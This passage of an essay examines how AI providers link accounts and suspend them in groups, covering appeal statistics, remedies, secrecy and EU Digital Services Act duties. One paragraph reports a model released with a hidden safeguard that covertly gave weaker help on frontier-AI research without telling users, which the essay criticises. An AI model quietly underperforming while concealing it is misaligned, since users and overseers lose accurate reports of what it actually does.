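- Websites nevertheless limited the shared addresses' traffic three times as often.

The likely reason is that a rate limit counts requests per address. A limit of 100 requests a minute is generous for one household, but 200 households sharing one address will exceed it if each sends one request a minute.

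Blocking a shared address outright is worse than limiting it, because one abuser can cause hundreds of other subscribers to lose access. Both limits and blocks most affect people in Africa and parts of Asia, where address sharing is most common. These measurements cover websites in general, and an AI provider that requires a login can avoid much of the problem by counting activity per account. The problem would return if the provider treated a shared address as strong evidence that two accounts belong together.

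### Colleagues suspended together

On 17 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company. Business Today's *"Never put all your eggs in one basket," fintech CTO warns* (2026) quotes the suspension email, which cited "a high volume of signals associated with your account" but did not identify any rule that Belo had broken. Staff lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. About 15 hours later, after Belo's technology chief had complained publicly, Anthropic restored access and called the suspension a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the publicity caused the reversal.

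In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a Hacker News post, alpinisme described a similar suspension that month at the agricultural technology company where they worked. About 70 colleagues woke up to emails that each contained a personal appeal link, and alpinisme searched their own recent activity for the cause before learning that everyone had received the same message. A day and a half later, Anthropic had not replied. The company's separate API account still worked and was still billed, although its administrators could no longer see the usage, so if somebody at the company was dangerous, they could have carried on through the API. This is one person's unconfirmed account.

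Anthropic has not explained what triggered either suspension, so it is unclear whether it blamed everyone for one employee's activity or misread the activity of the whole organisation. In both cases employees had their own accounts, so Anthropic could have sanctioned individuals without relying on end-user identifiers.

### Honest customers of a reseller

Closing a reseller's account, such as the one behind the orthopoxvirus grant application, cuts off all the reseller's customers. The people whose requests Moonshot secretly relayed to Claude could not have known they depended on accounts Anthropic might close.

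These people also can't appeal, because Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and a reseller's customer doesn't have that login. Some of them may have knowingly evaded Anthropic's ban on use from unsupported countries, which is a fair reason to refuse them service but not to blame them for another customer's requests.

### Three claims that need different evidence

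| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| These accounts are linked | Shared cards, devices or logins, or closely matched activity | A family, an office or a shared network |
| This group did harm | What the model produced, and what people did with it | Authorised security testing, coursework or ordinary research |
| This person or state is responsible | Evidence of who controlled the accounts and for whom they worked | Theft, a reseller, or someone acting without orders |

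Evidence for one part of an accusation may not settle the next. A shared payment card may prove that 20 accounts are linked without showing that any of them did harm. The uncertainty also accumulates. If a provider is 95% sure that the accounts are linked, 90% sure that the linked group did harm, and 80% sure who ran the group if both are true, it can be only about 68% sure of the full accusation (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8).

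Microsoft handled the claims separately in the Storm-2139 case. When it went to court, it knew the defendants only by their websites and tools, which was enough to ask for control of the infrastructure. It later identified people in Iran, China, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. The Record reports that Microsoft also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names. It could disrupt the service without publicly accusing everyone it had found.

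Blaming a state requires a further step. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts "linked to Chinese law enforcement" in February. Such a link could mean that officials ordered the work, or that someone connected to them did it on their own initiative. If the accounts broke its rules, OpenAI could justify the ban without knowing which was true, but a government would need to know before imposing sanctions.

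### How many bans are appealed and reversed?

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

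In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or 3.3%. In the following six months, it overturned about 25 times as many. Bans had also risen more than sixteenfold in a year, from 690,000 in early 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or banned a different mix of users. The totals don't separate accounts banned individually from accounts banned as a group, so they can't show how often Anthropic linked accounts wrongly.

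OpenAI's published figures are harder to compare. *Trust & transparency* gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports, while figures on EU user complaints are in separate spreadsheets. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI reports warnings under suspensions of service and counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several. The suspension total is therefore higher than the number of people who lost access.

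Social media and other platforms reverse a much larger share. According to the European Commission, they have overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed internally. Most people who lose a post or a video have a different kind of complaint from someone whose AI account was closed, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic is more accurate.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

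The reversal rate covers only people who appealed. In early 2026 there was about one appeal for every 29 bans. A company that has lost 60 accounts will almost certainly appeal, but an operator with thousands of disposable accounts or an innocent casual user who can switch to another chatbot may not bother.

Reviewers also miss mistakes when they recheck the evidence for a link but not the conclusion drawn from it. If software linked two accounts because they share a payment card, and the reviewer only confirms that the card matches, the appeal fails even if the owners are a married couple.

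A rough formula combines the two problems:

mistaken bans = overturned bans ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their cases that reviewers correct)

The table applies the formula to the 42,000 reversals and 11.4 million bans of early 2026. The assumptions are invented, and the formula counts every reversal as the correction of a mistake.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Mistakes that reviewers correct | Mistaken bans | Share of all bans |
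|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 25% | 3.4 million | 29% |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic, but the published totals don't rule it out. The number of reversals can also overstate the number of mistakes, because a reviewer may give a guilty user a second chance.

A provider could measure the error rate by drawing a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed, and giving reviewers evidence that the detector had not used. If 30 bans in a sample of 1,000 proved mistaken, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. Group bans would need their own sample, because their error rate could be high even if the overall rate were low.

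### Remedies and what they cost

A provider can limit the damage of a mistake by slowing an account down, switching off its riskiest functions or asking for verification before closing it. These graded responses also warn a real attacker, who then has a chance to finish the job or move elsewhere. That risk is reasonable to take when a company's staff have sent some ambiguous questions over several weeks, but not when an intrusion is under way.

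At ten minutes each, human review of all 11.4 million bans would take 1.9 million hours, or the work of roughly 2,000 full-time reviewers for six months. Reviewing only group sanctions, before they are imposed, would take far less time because one decision covers many people. An hour spent reviewing Belo would have been less than a minute per account. The reviewer needs to look for an innocent explanation, though. American tax investigators often seized structured cash without first interviewing its owner, so human involvement didn't protect the owners.

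Reviewing each account separately catches accounts wrongly included in an otherwise correct group. If each of 20 accounts has a 97% chance of belonging to the group, and the errors are independent, there is about a 46% chance that at least one doesn't belong. Reviewers should check whether each account belongs with the others. If they instead check whether each account's own requests are harmful, they will clear any group that has split its work well.

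Links also need expiry dates, because people change addresses and employers. Giotsas and Fayed analysed traffic in 24-hour periods, partly because internet companies reassign IP addresses. A link based on an IP address might last a day, while one based on a bank card could last for months. If a customer reports a theft, the provider should immediately remove the thief's activity from that customer's history, however old it is. Expiry makes most sense for weak signals, because it also helps attackers who are willing to wait.

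A provider can also correct mistakes without waiting for appeals. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had incorrectly suspended some accounts, and it restored them for everyone affected. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) says the incident lasted two hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI didn't publish the cause, which may have had nothing to do with linking. Likewise, if one member of a group wins an appeal because the link was wrong, the provider should recheck everyone else it caught with that link, without waiting for them to appeal.

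Rules that make an appeal final can hinder such corrections. *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a forum complaint about a mass suspension in mid-2026, claims that users who waited got their accounts back, while those who had already lost an appeal did not. OpenAI's representative disputed that the poster's case was part of the mass suspension and said specialists had reviewed it manually. The representative also confirmed that support staff cannot reopen a final decision. Finality spares reviewers repeat appeals, but it should have an exception for new evidence, including evidence that the detector was faulty.

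Anthropic lets people with Free, Pro or Max accounts export their data after a ban under its usage policy, so even a correct ban need not destroy their work. A similar option for business teams would have reduced the harm to Belo's staff while they waited.

### Should providers keep their reasons secret?

A detailed explanation can show an offender what to change. If a provider tells an offender that it linked their accounts through a payment card, they will use different cards for the next set. The explanation can also reveal another person's private information, such as that a spouse has an account.

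Anthropic took secrecy further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, explains that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". After an outcry, it made the safeguard visible, apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

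People can at least report false positives when a restriction is visible. If it is hidden, an honest researcher who gets poor answers may blame the model or their own prompt, and the provider never hears about the mistake.

Secrecy also protects providers less than it seems to, because someone with thousands of accounts can learn from bans by comparing which accounts survive. Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts soon after Anthropic banned the first. An honest user has one account and can't make that comparison. The agricultural company's staff were left wondering whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused their suspension.

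A provider can explain a decision without publishing its detector. It could name the rule, state whether the evidence came from the user's own requests or from a link to other accounts, and identify the general type of link. It would withhold thresholds, exact signals and other people's details from the user, but show them to an independent reviewer bound to confidentiality. Even the type of link helps an attacker somewhat, so a provider might reasonably delay that part for days or weeks while an investigation is active. That risk is a weak reason for never explaining the decision.

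### Which legal duties apply?

The clearest duties come from the European Union's *Digital Services Act*, though they depend on how the law classifies a service.

| Type of service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary service | Enforce terms proportionately; report complaints, reversals and the possible error rate of automated tools |
| Hosting service, which stores information at users' request | Also give a specific statement of reasons for suspending an account over the user's content, including the facts relied on and any use of automation |
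| Online platform, a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public | Also offer free internal complaints for at least six months, and access to outside dispute settlement |

Small companies are exempt from some of these duties. Online platforms must also suspend users who often post manifestly illegal content, after warning them and assessing each case individually. In the text from the Council of the EU (2022), that assessment covers the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. If an AI provider applied the same test, counting the share would help a large organisation with one offender.

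AI services fit these categories awkwardly. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and that the status of ordinary chat is still open. The duties to give reasons and handle complaints apply to hosting services and platforms, so designation as a search engine does not by itself entitle a suspended ChatGPT user to either.

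A chatbot that saves conversations is arguably a hosting service, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes services that store information for their users. OpenAI and Anthropic accept this only in part. OpenAI's cover letter lists ChatGPT among the services it reports on and accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law.

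The duty to give reasons may not cover a ban based on a link between accounts, because it applies to suspensions over information that the user provided. If a provider closes an account because it uses the same card as an offender's account, the provider could argue that the user's content was not the reason for the ban. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions could still apply, since they don't depend on content.

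Outside dispute settlement, where it is available, has limited force because the dispute body can't impose a binding result and depends on the platform for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content that an independent review needs. Disputes over linked accounts would be even harder to settle, because much of the evidence would be other people's records.
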